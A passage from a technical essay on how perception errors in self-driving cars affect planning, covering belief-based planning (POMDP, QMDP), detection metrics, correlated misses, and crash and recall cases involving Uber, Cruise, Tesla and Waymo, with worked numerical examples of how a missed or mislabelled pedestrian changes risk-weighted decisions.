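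Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extend the linear theory to include some missed detections in *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception*. In their simulation, a car follows another vehicle that its perception module sometimes fails to detect. During a miss, the controller stops using the measured distance and relies on relative speed. The controller kept the car stable even when misses took up about 43% of the time, while three other controllers failed under the same condition. But it needs a signal that a miss is happening. Such a signal is plausible when a vehicle directly ahead disappears from the object list, but a child the car has never detected was never on the list. The misses also occur at fixed rates, regardless of what the car does.

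On the street with the van, edging left past it changes what the car can detect as well as where the car is. Control theorists say such an action has a dual effect, because it both moves the system and changes how uncertain the controller will be later. In 1974 Bar-Shalom and Tse published an influential theorem that, with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, certainty equivalence holds exactly when there is no dual effect. Derpich and Yüksel found an error in half of the proof. Certainty equivalence always holds without a dual effect, but it can sometimes hold with one too.

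In their counterexample, the sensor reports nothing at first and then only whether x is positive or negative. The best first estimate is zero, so the full-information rule, applied to that estimate, is to do nothing. Doing nothing also makes the next reading as informative as possible. At the van, making progress and gathering information conflict, because holding speed in the middle of the lane is quickest but slowing down and moving over is most informative.

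### Planning on beliefs

Suppose there is a 0.1 chance that a pedestrian is about to step out from behind a van. Braking would prevent a collision, but it carries a penalty of 1 for delay and discomfort whether or not anyone is there. A collision carries a penalty of 1,000.

| Action | Cost if the gap is empty (0.9) | Cost if a pedestrian is there (0.1) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive on | 0 | 1,000 | 100 |
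| Brake | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A planner that receives only the most likely state, an empty street, drives on, with an expected loss of 100. A planner that receives the 0.1 probability that somebody is there brakes, with a loss of 1. A planner that receives the true state brakes only when somebody is there, with an average loss of 0.1. Incomplete information accounts for only 0.9 of the 99.9 difference between the first planner and the last. The other 99 comes from reducing the probability to a best guess before the planner could use it. Better sensors would help, but in this case passing on the probability would help nearly as much.

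The weaker form of separation is based on how Kaelbling and colleagues divide a decision-maker in a POMDP into a state estimator, which maintains the belief, and a policy, which chooses an action from it. They say that acting on the most probable state may be reasonable in some cases but is "not sufficient in general". The full belief is sufficient, meaning that no further detail from past observations or actions could improve the planner's decision. This holds for any costs and any kind of noise, provided that the model is right and the estimator calculates the belief correctly.

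After action a and observation o, the estimator updates the belief as follows:

b′(s′) = Z(o | s′, a) × Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s) / P(o | a, b)

The sum is the predicted probability of the next state, Z is the probability of the observation in that state, and the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose that any pedestrian would now be partly in view, and that the detector misses a partly visible pedestrian in 40% of frames but never reports one who isn't there. After one empty frame, the chance of a pedestrian falls from 0.1 to 0.04 / 0.94, or about 0.043. With the costs above, braking is worthwhile whenever the chance exceeds 0.001, so the planner should still brake. If misses in successive frames were independent, it would take six empty frames to bring the chance below that threshold. A planner given only a list of detected objects would treat the street as clear after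 the first empty frame.

In some driving research, the state already includes unseen people who may not exist. *Towards Intelligible Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) gives a possible pedestrian near an obstruction a variable that is 1 if the person exists and 0 if not, along with a position, a velocity and traits such as aggressiveness. In *BeyondSight*, Papais (2026) shows that when another vehicle completely hid a road user, an existing system without such an entry dropped the road user and planned a path across their actual future course. *BeyondSight* kept a hypothesis about the hidden road user and left more room.

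The object lists described earlier contain part of a belief. Autoware's existence probability of 0.47 for the pedestrian is useful to a planner that can weigh it, but the list omits candidates below the detector's threshold and anyone no sensor has picked up. EthicAR and the planner that Tolksdorf and colleagues tested receive no existence probabilities.

Even with a full belief, the planner isn't independent of the sensors in every respect. Hauskrecht (2011), in *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, writes the value of a belief as:

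V(b) = maxₐ [ Σₛ b(s) R(s, a) + γ Σₒ P(o | b, a) V(b′) ]

Here γ, a number below 1, gives less weight to later rewards. The second sum runs over the car's possible next observations, whose probabilities come from Z. To judge whether slowing down will give a useful view, the planner needs a model of how well the sensors perform from the new position. Engineers can build perception and the planner separately, but a planner tuned for one set of sensors may not be the best for another, even if both sets supply correct beliefs.

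The other obstacle is computation. An exact solution requires a value for every possible belief, and the usual methods represent these values with a set of linear functions. Hauskrecht's test problem was a maze of 20 rooms with six actions and eight observations. His formula gives an upper limit of six functions after one step and about ten million after two. Many are redundant, but none of the exact methods he tried could solve the maze. *Occlusion-Aware Contingency Safety-Critical Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) likewise describes POMDP methods for hidden traffic as computationally intractable as problems grow.

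A planner can avoid the computation by preparing for the worst case. The planner in *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) ensures that the car could stop if there were a stationary vehicle just outside its field of view. In a simulated drive over a hill crest, this planner could stop in time for a hidden vehicle, but a version that checked only visible obstacles could not. The approach needs no probabilities, but it treats a crest that almost never hides a vehicle the same as one that often does.

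### The QMDP approximation

Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling (1995), in *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments*, introduced a much cheaper approximation called QMDP. The researcher first solves the problem as if the state were always known. This gives Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s and acting perfectly from then on with full information. The planner then averages these values over its belief and picks the best action:

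π(b) = argmaxₐ Σₛ b(s) Q(s, a)

In the example with the costs of 1 and 1,000, QMDP correctly chooses to brake, because averaging over both possibilities gives driving on an expected cost of 100. Its flaw appears when the car has more than one decision to make, because Q is calculated as if all uncertainty will vanish after one step, whatever the car does.

Suppose the car is further back and can slow down now, at a cost of 0.2. If it does, it will have a view past the van before the last point at which it can brake. If it keeps its speed, the van will still block the view at that point. The chance of a pedestrian and the other costs are the same as before.

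| Action now | What follows | Actual expected cost | Expected cost under QMDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ease off | The car sees the gap and brakes only if someone is there | 0.2 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Keep speed | The car cannot see the gap and has to brake in any case | 1 | 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 |

Easing off is the better choice, but QMDP assigns keeping speed only a third of the penalty, because the calculation assumes full information about the pedestrian in both cases. The car therefore keeps its speed, reaches the van with no more information than before, and brakes hard for a gap that is empty nine times out of ten. QMDP never slows the car to see more, because it assigns no value to gaining information.

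A QMDP planner can still slow the car for reasons other than gathering information. According to *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (2014), actions that gather information always look suboptimal under the QMDP approximation. Hauskrecht points out that a QMDP controller may still choose them. An action can be second best in every state and still have the best average if the best action in each state is very bad in the others. If the planner slows the car for this reason, any better view it gets is a by-product.

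QMDP does not choose actions to gather information, but researchers who apply it to driving have argued that this doesn't matter for their problems. *Autonomous Vehicle Speed Control for Safe Navigation of Occluded Pedestrian Crosswalk* (2018) justifies the method by saying that the car's actions "are not information gathering". *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Scene Decomposition for Navigating Complex Urban Environments* (2019) concedes the limitation, but argues that the car gathers information naturally as it moves toward its goal. That is enough if the view opens while the car still has room to stop. At the van, the view opens too late unless the car has already slowed, so the argument depends on the layout of the street and the car's speed.

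Sunberg and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Improving Automated Driving through Planning with Human Internal States*, compared these methods in a simulation where a car had to cross from the rightmost to the leftmost lane of a four-lane freeway within a kilometre. The simulation gave the car the exact position and speed of every vehicle but hid how aggressive or timid the other drivers were. They ran each planner 5,000 times at each of several trade-offs between safety and reaching the leftmost lane in time.

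A planner that acted on the average of its belief (certainty equivalence) often reached the far lane but caused too many unsafe situations. QMDP did better. POMCPOW, an approximate method that accounts for future uncertainty, beat QMDP only in some cases. Sunberg and Kochenderfer explain that the car could learn about the other drivers without taking actions that hurt its performance. POMCPOW's advantage was clearest when a driver's traits were unrelated to one another. When the traits were correlated, so that a driver's speed revealed the others, all three planners performed almost as well as one given full information.

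These results are encouraging for approximate methods, since the simulation had up to ten vehicles. They don't extend to a street with blind spots, because the planner always had the position of every vehicle.

### What a score with the true state can establish

The best result attainable with the true state is always at least as good as the best result attainable without it. A planner with the true state could simply ignore its advantage: it could generate imperfect observations from the same probabilities Z and then do whatever the best partly informed planner would do. It would do equally well on average, and it might find something better. Hauskrecht gives the bound in terms of value, with the QMDP estimate in between:

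V*(b) ≤ V_QMDP(b) ≤ Σₛ b(s) V_MDP(s)

For costs, the inequalities are reversed. In the first braking example, the lowest achievable cost is 1 when the planner acts on its belief and 0.1 when it knows the true state.

A planner with perfect perception can show that a harm is unavoidable, provided it is the best planner possible. If a pedestrian steps out four metres ahead of a car that needs 5.3 metres to stop, and the best planner with the true state could not avoid them by braking or steering, then no planner with real sensors could.

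A trained planner usually isn't optimal, so its score with accurate perception isn't an upper bound on its score with imperfect perception, because perception errors can improve its driving. If a planner tends to pass people too closely, a perception module that overestimates their width by 30 centimetres will lead it to leave more room. Li and Yang's analysis allows for such cases, since an error can strengthen the preference for the right action as well as weaken it.

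The bound also says nothing about how two trained planners will rank. Suppose that planner A causes an average harm of 1 per thousand encounters with pedestrians when its input is accurate, and would cause 200 if the perception module missed every pedestrian. Planner B, which drives more slowly and leaves more room, causes 2 and 50. If the module misses a fraction m of pedestrians, the expected harms are:

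A: (1 − m) × 1 + m × 200 = 1 + 199m

B: (1 − m) × 2 + m × 50 = 2 + 48m

| Miss rate | Harm with planner A | Harm with planner B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.5% | 2.00 | 2.24 |
| 1% | 2.99 | 2.48 |
| 2% | 4.98 | 2.96 |

With exact input, planner A does half as much harm as planner B, but at a miss rate of 2% it does about 68% more. They do equal harm when the miss rate m satisfies 1 + 199m = 2 + 48m, which gives m = 1/151, or about 0.66%. A test that gives the planners the true state measures only the first row. To predict which planner would do less harm on a road, a researcher also needs the miss rate and the harm each planner does after a miss.

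A would still rank ahead of B at any miss rate if it also did less harm than B after a miss. A researcher can check this without building a perception module, by deleting pedestrians from the simulator's object list and running both planners again. The calculation above also gives both planners the same miss rate, which favors A if B's wider path past parked vehicles lets its sensors detect pedestrians sooner. If B missed 1% of pedestrians and A missed 2%, the harm would be 2.48 for B and 4.98 for A.

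## What real perception systems get wrong

Planner B did less harm than planner A once the perception module missed more than about two pedestrians in every 300. To apply that result to a real car, a researcher would need the car's miss rate per encounter, which is the share of pedestrians it encounters but fails to detect in time. Public benchmarks don't measure this rate. Misses are also only part of the problem, because a car can hit a pedestrian it has detected. This happened in two of the best-known crashes between a self-driving car and a pedestrian, in Tempe in 2018 and San Francisco in 2023.

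### Missed and false detections

Detectors miss people mainly because the sensors pick up too little of them. Suppose a lidar's beams are 0.2 degrees apart horizontally and 0.4 degrees vertically. At 20 metres, about 87 laser points land on an adult 1.7 metres tall and half a metre wide. At 60 metres, fewer than 10 do, because the number falls with the square of the distance. A parked car that blocks the view of the person's legs may remove half of those. A camera loses pixels in the same way. Piazzoni and colleagues add that fewer or weaker sensors cover some areas around the car, and that dark or non-reflective surfaces can weaken detection by lidar.

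A false detection arises when something else produces a similar pattern, such as a poster of a person or a reflection in a shop window. Engineers measure both kinds of error with two ratios. Recall is the share of real pedestrians that the detector finds, and precision is the share of its reported pedestrians that are real. In an invented test with 1,000 labelled pedestrians, the detector's threshold might affect them like this:

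| Threshold | Pedestrians found | False detections | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 800 | 50 | 80% | 94% |
| 0.20 | 900 | 300 | 90% | 75% |

The usual benchmark score, average precision, combines the precision at every level of recall into one number between 0 and 1. A car on the road runs its detector at particular thresholds, and the recall at those thresholds can't be worked out from the score. A detector that scores 0.85 may therefore miss more or less than 15% of pedestrians.

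The score also depends on what counts as a detection. Benchmarks often divide the area shared by the detector's box and the labelled box by the total area the two cover. Piazzoni and colleagues cite a benchmark that requires a ratio of at least 0.7 for a car and 0.5 for a pedestrian. For boxes seen from above, the detection of a half-metre-wide pedestrian fails if the detector's box is more than 17 centimetres to one side. The benchmark then counts a miss and a false detection, although a planner could still have avoided the person. The detection of a 4.4-metre-long car passes even when the box is 75 centimetres too far forward, an error that could matter a great deal to a planner working out a safe gap.

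*Reliable detection of pedestrians in road traffic*, an overview from the German research institute Fraunhofer, says that neural-network detectors did not meet the usual safety expectations, such as a detection rate above 99%. It suggests using a detector only in conditions where it performs well enough. For pedestrians, these might be a height between 50 and 250 centimetres, a distance of 3 to 50 metres, and less than half the body concealed. Someone stepping out from behind a van is at first too concealed to meet the last condition, and this is when the car most needs to detect them.

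### Frames and encounters

Even a recall of 99% isn't a miss rate of 1% per encounter. Benchmarks count labelled objects frame by frame, and a pedestrian who is in view for five seconds appears in 50 frames at ten frames per second. Two detectors with the same recall can treat those people very differently, as in this invented test with 100 pedestrians and 5,000 labels:

| Detector | What it misses | Recall by frame | People never detected |
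|---|---|---|---|
| First | Every pedestrian, in 5 scattered frames out of 50 | 90% | 0 |
| Second | 10 pedestrians, in all 50 frames | 90% | 10 |

A tracker could bridge nearly all of the first detector's gaps but none of the second detector's misses, because it needs a detection to start from. Standard scores don't show this difference. Piazzoni and colleagues describe this as a problem of temporal relevance, meaning that failing to detect someone for one long interval may matter more than the average error over the same period.

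They also point out that the usual scores give every object the same weight. A pedestrian walking away behind a fence counts as much as one stepping off the kerb. A detector could improve its score by finding more pedestrians like the one behind the fence, without making the car any safer. To estimate the rate that matters for planners A and B, a researcher would have to count only the people whose path could meet the car's, and check whether the car detected each of them while it could still brake or steer away.

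A car's miss rate per encounter may be much lower than a single detector's miss rate in a benchmark, because the car combines several sensors and many frames. It may also be higher, if people who are hard to detect are more likely to be in danger.

### Errors in an entry

A perception system can report an object with the wrong class. This tends to happen when the object's appearance falls between two categories, as with a person pushing a bicycle, or when the sensors pick up only part of it. Engineers measure these errors with a confusion matrix, a table of true classes against reported ones. A benchmark that scores each class separately instead counts a pedestrian labelled as a cyclist as two errors, a missed pedestrian and a false cyclist. Piazzoni and colleagues ask whether such an error matters if the car brakes for the person anyway. They find no straightforward answer, since a wrong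 class can also lead to an unsafe response.

Position errors come from sparse data, imperfect calibration and partly hidden bodies, and they often cause velocity errors. Suppose a tracker estimates speed from two positions a tenth of a second apart, each with a typical error of 10 centimetres. If the errors are independent, the distance between the positions is typically off by about 14 centimetres and the speed by 1.4 metres per second, which is about walking speed. Using positions half a second apart reduces the speed error to 0.28 metres per second, but the estimate then changes more slowly when somebody stops or starts to run. Radar measures speed directly, but only the part of it toward or away from the sensor, which is almost zero for a pedestrian crossing straight ahead.

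The nuScenes benchmark, a public collection of labelled driving data, reports average errors in position, size, heading and velocity. These averages include only objects that the detector found. A detector that misses every difficult pedestrian can therefore have a smaller average error than one that finds them but misjudges their positions.

A track breaks when the software fails to connect a new detection with an earlier one, for example after a person passes behind a lamp post or two pedestrians cross paths. The person then either receives a new identity or takes over somebody else's. A common score, multiple object tracking accuracy, treats this as one error among others:

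MOTA = 1 − (misses + false detections + identity switches) / number of labelled objects

With 1,000 labels, 60 misses and 30 false detections, the tracking score is 0.91 without identity switches and 0.90 with ten. But a single switch can erase the history the planner would have used to infer that someone was walking into the road.

### Delay and hidden people

The sensor needs time to complete a scan, the detector to process it, and the tracker to confirm that a new object is real. Engineers can measure the total delay by comparing when the sensor took the measurement with when the result becomes available. Ordinary detection benchmarks don't measure this delay. They compare each output with the labels for the frame it came from, so a detector that takes half a second isn't penalized for being slow.

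A car travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second) and braking at 6 metres per second squared needs 16.1 metres to stop. If a pedestrian stands 16.1 metres ahead and the brakes act at once, the car stops just in time. If the brakes act half a second late, the car travels 6.9 metres before it starts to slow. It then has 9.2 metres left for braking and hits the pedestrian at about 33 km/h.

Moving each object forward along its estimated course, as Autoware's tracker does, corrects the delay for people who keep walking steadily but can increase the error for those who suddenly change speed. A pedestrian who has been walking at 1.4 metres per second and stops at the kerb appears 0.7 metres into the road, while one who has just started to run still appears on the pavement.

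Benchmarks also provide little evidence about people hidden from view, whom even flawless sensors would miss. Labellers work from the sensor recordings, and nuScenes excludes from scoring any object with no laser or radar points on it. A car could therefore get a perfect score without ever detecting anyone hidden behind a van.

### Why errors come in runs

A person who is hard to detect in one frame is usually hard to detect in the next, because the coat, the pose and the glare are still the same. At walking speed, someone moves only about 14 centimetres in a tenth of a second. Researchers sometimes ignore this correlation and treat perception errors as independent noise in each frame.

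The effect on long misses is very large. Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 10% of frames. If the misses are independent, the chance that it misses five given frames in a row, or half a second, is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. Now suppose that after a miss there is a 90% chance of missing the next frame too, while the overall miss rate remains 10%. The chance of missing the same five frames becomes:

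0.1 × 0.9⁴ = 0.066

This is about 6,600 times higher, although a test that counts frames would give both detectors the same recall.

Runs of errors also affect a planner that works from a belief. At the parked van, six empty frames were enough to bring the probability of a pedestrian below the level at which braking was worthwhile, but only if misses in successive frames were independent. If the detector either finds a particular person in every frame or never finds them at all, the probability falls from 0.1 to 0.043 after the first empty frame. The other five add no information, so the planner should still brake.

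Errors are also more common in some conditions than in others. Cameras collect less light at night. Rain scatters laser pulses and leaves drops on lenses, and a low sun can blind a camera for as long as the car drives toward it. In a crowd, people block one another from view, and a detector that discards overlapping boxes as duplicates may discard a real person. Detectors have trouble with unusual poses, such as crouching or lying in the road, because the training data contain few examples of them. Detection rates can also differ between groups of people, which raises a separate ethical question.

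An average over all conditions is a poor guide to any one of them. Suppose a car misses 0.2% of pedestrians in easy conditions and 8% in hard ones. If 5% of encounters occur in hard conditions, the overall miss rate is 0.59%, and planner A does slightly less harm than planner B (2.17 against 2.28 per thousand encounters). If the company extends its service later into the night and that share rises to 10%, the miss rate becomes 0.98% and planner A does more harm than planner B (2.95 against 2.47), even though the detector and both planners are unchanged.

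### Tempe, 2018

The most detailed public record of such errors in a crash comes from the NTSB, the US safety board that also investigated the Santa Monica collision. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. The car was travelling at about 44 mph when its radar first detected her, 5.6 seconds before the impact and roughly 350 feet (107 metres) away. The NTSB reconstructed what the software made of her from then on:

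| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
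| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly in its path |

The perception module never classified her as a pedestrian, but it detected an object near her position throughout. A test for missed detections would therefore have counted this encounter as a success.

Two design choices made the changing class much more harmful. Whenever the class changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path, so someone who had been crossing steadily for several seconds was repeatedly treated as a new object with no history. The software also based its predictions on typical goals for each class. It treated a vehicle or bicycle in a lane as likely to continue along it, and assumed an unknown object would stay where it was. It did not give pedestrians the goal of crossing the road outside a crosswalk, although Uber's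 cars had driven that route about 50,000 times and their operators had occasionally encountered people doing this.

With 1.2 seconds left before impact, avoiding the pedestrian would have required braking harder than the system's limit of 7 metres per second squared. Uber had programmed the planner to hold back braking for one second in such emergencies, because the company was worried about false alarms. The car then began only a gradual slowdown, since it was designed not to brake fully just to soften a collision. The human operator, whom Uber relied on to intervene, had been looking down toward a phone that was streaming a television show. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

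A planner test with exact input might not have revealed the danger. The software could predict a crossing from a pedestrian's velocity if it detected her continuously and kept classifying her the same way. With exact input, it would have had the right class in every frame and a complete history, so the car might well have braked in time. Piazzoni and colleagues cite the crash as a case where decision-making was not robust to realistic perception errors.

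Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changed, allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and stop delaying emergency braking. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, a version from September 2018 classified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, braked more than 4 seconds before it, and avoided the collision. Because the new version also classified her correctly, the simulation doesn't show how much the changes to prediction and braking would have helped with the old, unstable classifications.

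### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. Koopman (2024) analysed the event using the investigation report that Cruise commissioned, which includes a technical study by the engineering firm Exponent. According to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024), Exponent found that the Cruise car had accurately detected, classified and tracked both the pedestrian and the other vehicle before the impact.

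Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that after the impact, the woman fell out of the lidar's view and the car's left wheel ran over her before the car stopped. In the most serious perception error, the software mistook the frontal impact for a collision with the side of the car. It responded to side collisions by pulling over to the kerb, so the car drove on for about 20 feet (6 metres), reaching 7.7 mph, with the woman underneath. The software also failed to identify that the car was already in the lane next to the kerb.

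Pulling over is a sensible response if another car has clipped the side and nobody is in the way. The planner's choice would have been reasonable in that situation, but that was not what had happened. The choice can still be criticized, because the car had been tracking a pedestrian directly ahead moments earlier, and the absence of laser points did not establish that she was gone. Under a rule to stay put after any collision near a person, the car would have stayed still despite the perception error. A simulated test that ends at the first contact could not have exposed the problem, because the car pulled over after the collision.

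### Tesla and poor visibility

A perception module also has to detect when its sensors are no longer reliable. In October 2024, the US vehicle-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), began investigating how Tesla's Full Self-Driving software, which requires a supervising human driver, performs in reduced visibility. NHTSA's closing summary of that first stage lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. The agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis in March 2026.

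NHTSA is investigating 3,203,754 Tesla vehicles over how their Full Self-Driving software handles sun glare, fog and dust, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. The software relies on cameras and is supposed to detect when they are impaired and tell the driver to take over, but in nine crashes it failed to do so in time. Tesla released an update after the death of a pedestrian, but a later analysis found that it would have affected only three of the nine crashes. In July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla for more information about the potential failure to detect such conditions and warn drivers early enough (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026).

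The main fault under investigation lies in perception, including the module's estimate of its own reliability. An empty object list looks the same whether the road is clear or the cameras are dazzled. Suppose the planner at the parked van uses a miss rate of 40% per frame for pedestrians, but the true rate in glare is 95%. After six empty frames, with independent misses, the planner calculates the chance of a pedestrian as about 0.0005. The correct figure is 0.076, about 165 times higher. Even a planner that handles probabilities properly will drive on if those probabilities come from the wrong conditions.

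### Waymo and people hidden from view

Waymo's collision with a child in Santa Monica in January 2026 seems to have happened more because the child was hidden than because the car was slow to detect them. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the notice that opened the agency's investigation, describes the child running from behind a double-parked SUV during school drop-off, with other children and a crossing guard nearby. By Waymo's account, reported in Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026), the car detected the child immediately and slowed from 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact.

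If that account is right, the remaining question is whether the car was going too fast for the street before the child appeared. For a given braking distance and constant deceleration, the squares of the speeds differ by a fixed amount. A car that slows from 17 mph to 6 mph over some distance could have stopped completely over the same distance from:

√(17² − 6²) ≈ 16 mph

By a simplified calculation, a car driving about 1 mph slower and starting to brake at the same point would have stopped just short of where the collision happened. A small difference in speed, chosen before there is anyone to detect, can therefore determine whether a collision happens. NHTSA is investigating that choice, asking whether the car exercised appropriate caution near a school at a busy time.

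A second case involved a police officer directing traffic. *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a Vietnamese news report from Tiền Phong on Waymo's recall filings, describes how in May 2026 a Waymo car correctly recognised the officer's signal and stopped. Passing vehicles then hid the officer. After they passed, the car entered the intersection without a signal to proceed and collided with another vehicle. A crash report submitted to NHTSA from Austin, which appears to describe the same event, lists a speed of 8 mph and no injuries.

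The perception module had read the signal correctly, and the car could not have avoided losing sight of the officer later. The software's mistake was to drop the instruction when that happened. Many trackers keep estimating the position of a hidden object, but this case also required the car to retain the officer's instruction. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo completed a software update on 6 November, about two weeks before announcing the recall.

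### Closed lanes

Waymo's trouble with freeway construction shows how hard it can be to assign a fault to one part of the system. In April 2026, six of its cars in Phoenix failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into construction zones. In May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo says in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the software wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards over staying out of the construction zone, or did not recognise the zone. The first is a planning error and the second a perception error. The filing joins them with "and/or", so it is unclear how much each contributed.

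Waymo addressed both causes by improving the recognition of construction zones and giving them a higher priority over other hazards. The new software also slows the car when it detects that the car might be in a construction zone, so it acts on a probability instead of waiting for certainty. All the affected cars had the software by 29 June.

It did not solve the problem. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes in 11 more incidents between 1 October and 9 November. Waymo told regulators that nobody was hurt. According to Tiền Phong, in at least the first eight incidents the cars did not correctly recognise that cones, patrol cars or work vehicles had closed the lane. California barred Waymo from its freeways, and the company stopped freeway trips throughout the US. At the end of November, Waymo was still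 working on a permanent fix for the 4,488 cars covered by the new recall.

### Right perception, wrong decision

In April 2026, an unoccupied Waymo car reached a flooded section of road with a 40 mph speed limit. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that the car "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". The perception module had detected the hazard and marked it as uncertain, but the car wrongly slowed down for possibly deep water instead of stopping. Waymo first kept its cars away from places and times with a high risk of flooding while it developed a final remedy.

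The school bus recall of December 2025 is the clearest example involving a risk to pedestrians. US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may be crossing. Some Waymo cars stopped, or began to, and then drove on while the signals were still active. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), its software included a feature for getting out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. In August 2025, Waymo released a new method for predicting other road users' intentions. With that method, the software sometimes classified the waiting car as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and prioritized moving out of the way over staying stopped.

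The cars responded to the bus before setting off again, and the filing attributes the fault to a wrong prediction and a wrong priority, not to a failure to detect the bus. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. It did not say how many stopped school buses its cars had encountered, so nobody can calculate an error rate per encounter from the filing.

In November 2025, Waymo installed a fix that gave priority to staying stopped for a school bus. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry, covering nearly 3,000 cars, into whether the fix had worked. The Straits Times reports that most of the violations under review happened after Waymo said it had deployed the fix. Better sensors would not have corrected the earlier priority that Waymo described in its filing. A simulator that supplied the true state could have revealed the problem if the test included a stopped school bus and used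 the same prediction software as the car.

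## How perception errors change an ethical decision

A planner with well-chosen priorities can still apply them to the wrong set of people. In the planner that Geisslinger and colleagues built, a pedestrian missing from the object list adds nothing to the average risk, the equality term or the worst possible harm, however much weight the designers gave to pedestrians' safety.

### A missing pedestrian

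Suppose a car can take either of two paths past a pedestrian, a cyclist and an oncoming car. The risks in this example are invented, and much higher than in ordinary driving so that the differences are easy to follow.

| | Path 1 | Path 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk to pedestrian | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Risk to cyclist | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Risk to oncoming car | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Average risk, everyone listed | 0.12 | 0.07 |
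| Average risk, pedestrian missed | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Equality term, everyone listed | 0.187 | 0.033 |
| Equality term, pedestrian missed | 0.02 | 0.04 |

When the perception module detects everyone, the planner chooses path 2, which has the lower average risk and spreads it more evenly. If the module misses the pedestrian, path 1 scores better on both average risk and evenness, so the planner switches to it and exposes the pedestrian to six times the risk. In each case one path is better on both terms, so no choice of weights between them would prevent the switch.

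The planner's own figures do not reveal the error. When the pedestrian is missing from its list, the average risk it calculates falls from 0.07 to 0.03, while the true average rises from 0.07 to 0.12. A limit on acceptable risk also fails. A limit of 0.20 would normally rule out path 1, where the pedestrian's risk is 0.30, but without the pedestrian the highest risk the planner calculates on that path is 0.04, so it allows the path.

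A false detection can make the planner choose the worse path. Suppose, with the same numbers, that only the cyclist and the oncoming car are there, but the module also reports a pedestrian. The planner then takes path 2 instead of path 1 and raises the cyclist's risk from 0.02 to 0.10 without protecting anyone.

A planner may also count the pedestrian's risk at less than its full value. If it counts a share w, path 2 has the lower total risk as long as:

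0.16 + 0.05w < 0.06 + 0.30w, which means w > 0.4

The pedestrian in the sample object list for the parked-van street had a 0.47 probability of existing. A planner that multiplied the risk by that probability would still take path 2, but one that ignored every entry below 0.5 would take path 1.

The responsibility term, which discounts the risk to people who helped create the danger, can have a similar effect. To judge responsibility, Geisslinger and colleagues' planner calculates the area that each road user could reach without breaking a traffic rule. If a possible collision lies outside that area, the planner can treat the road user as responsible. An error of a metre or two might make someone on a crossing appear to be just outside the crossing. In this example, if the planner then discounted the risk to that person by more than 60% on both paths, the car would switch to path 1.

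### A wrong label

Suppose a 1,500-kilogram car hits a standing 75-kilogram pedestrian at 10 metres per second (22 mph). By the formula for impact speed, the pedestrian's speed changes by:

1,500 / (1,500 + 75) × 10 ≈ 9.5 m/s

If the planner takes the pedestrian for another 1,500-kilogram car, the result is:

1,500 / (1,500 + 1,500) × 10 = 5 m/s

With the constants that Li and Okhrin use, and no adjustment for the area of impact, the harm values are:

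| Class in the object list | Assumed mass | Harm to the pedestrian | Harm to the car's occupants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 75 kg | 0.059 | 0.012 |
| Cyclist | 90 kg | 0.058 | 0.013 |
| Car | 1,500 kg | 0.027 | 0.027 |

Mistaking a pedestrian for a cyclist hardly changes the calculated harm, though it can change the predicted path. Mistaking a pedestrian for a car cuts the calculated harm to the pedestrian by more than half and doubles that to the occupants. The two values are then equal, so the equality term treats the collision as perfectly fair, although the pedestrian would actually suffer almost five times as much harm as the occupants. Uber's software made this kind of mistake in Tempe.

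The table understates the problem because it uses one harm curve throughout. With Geisslinger and colleagues' separate curves, a wrong label would select the wrong curve as well as produce the wrong speed change to enter into it.

A wrong label affects the decision less than a missed detection does. In this example, it reduces the estimated harm to the pedestrian to 46% of the correct value. If it reduced the estimated risk on both of the earlier paths by the same proportion, the planner would still choose path 2, by a narrow margin.

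### Who is missed most often

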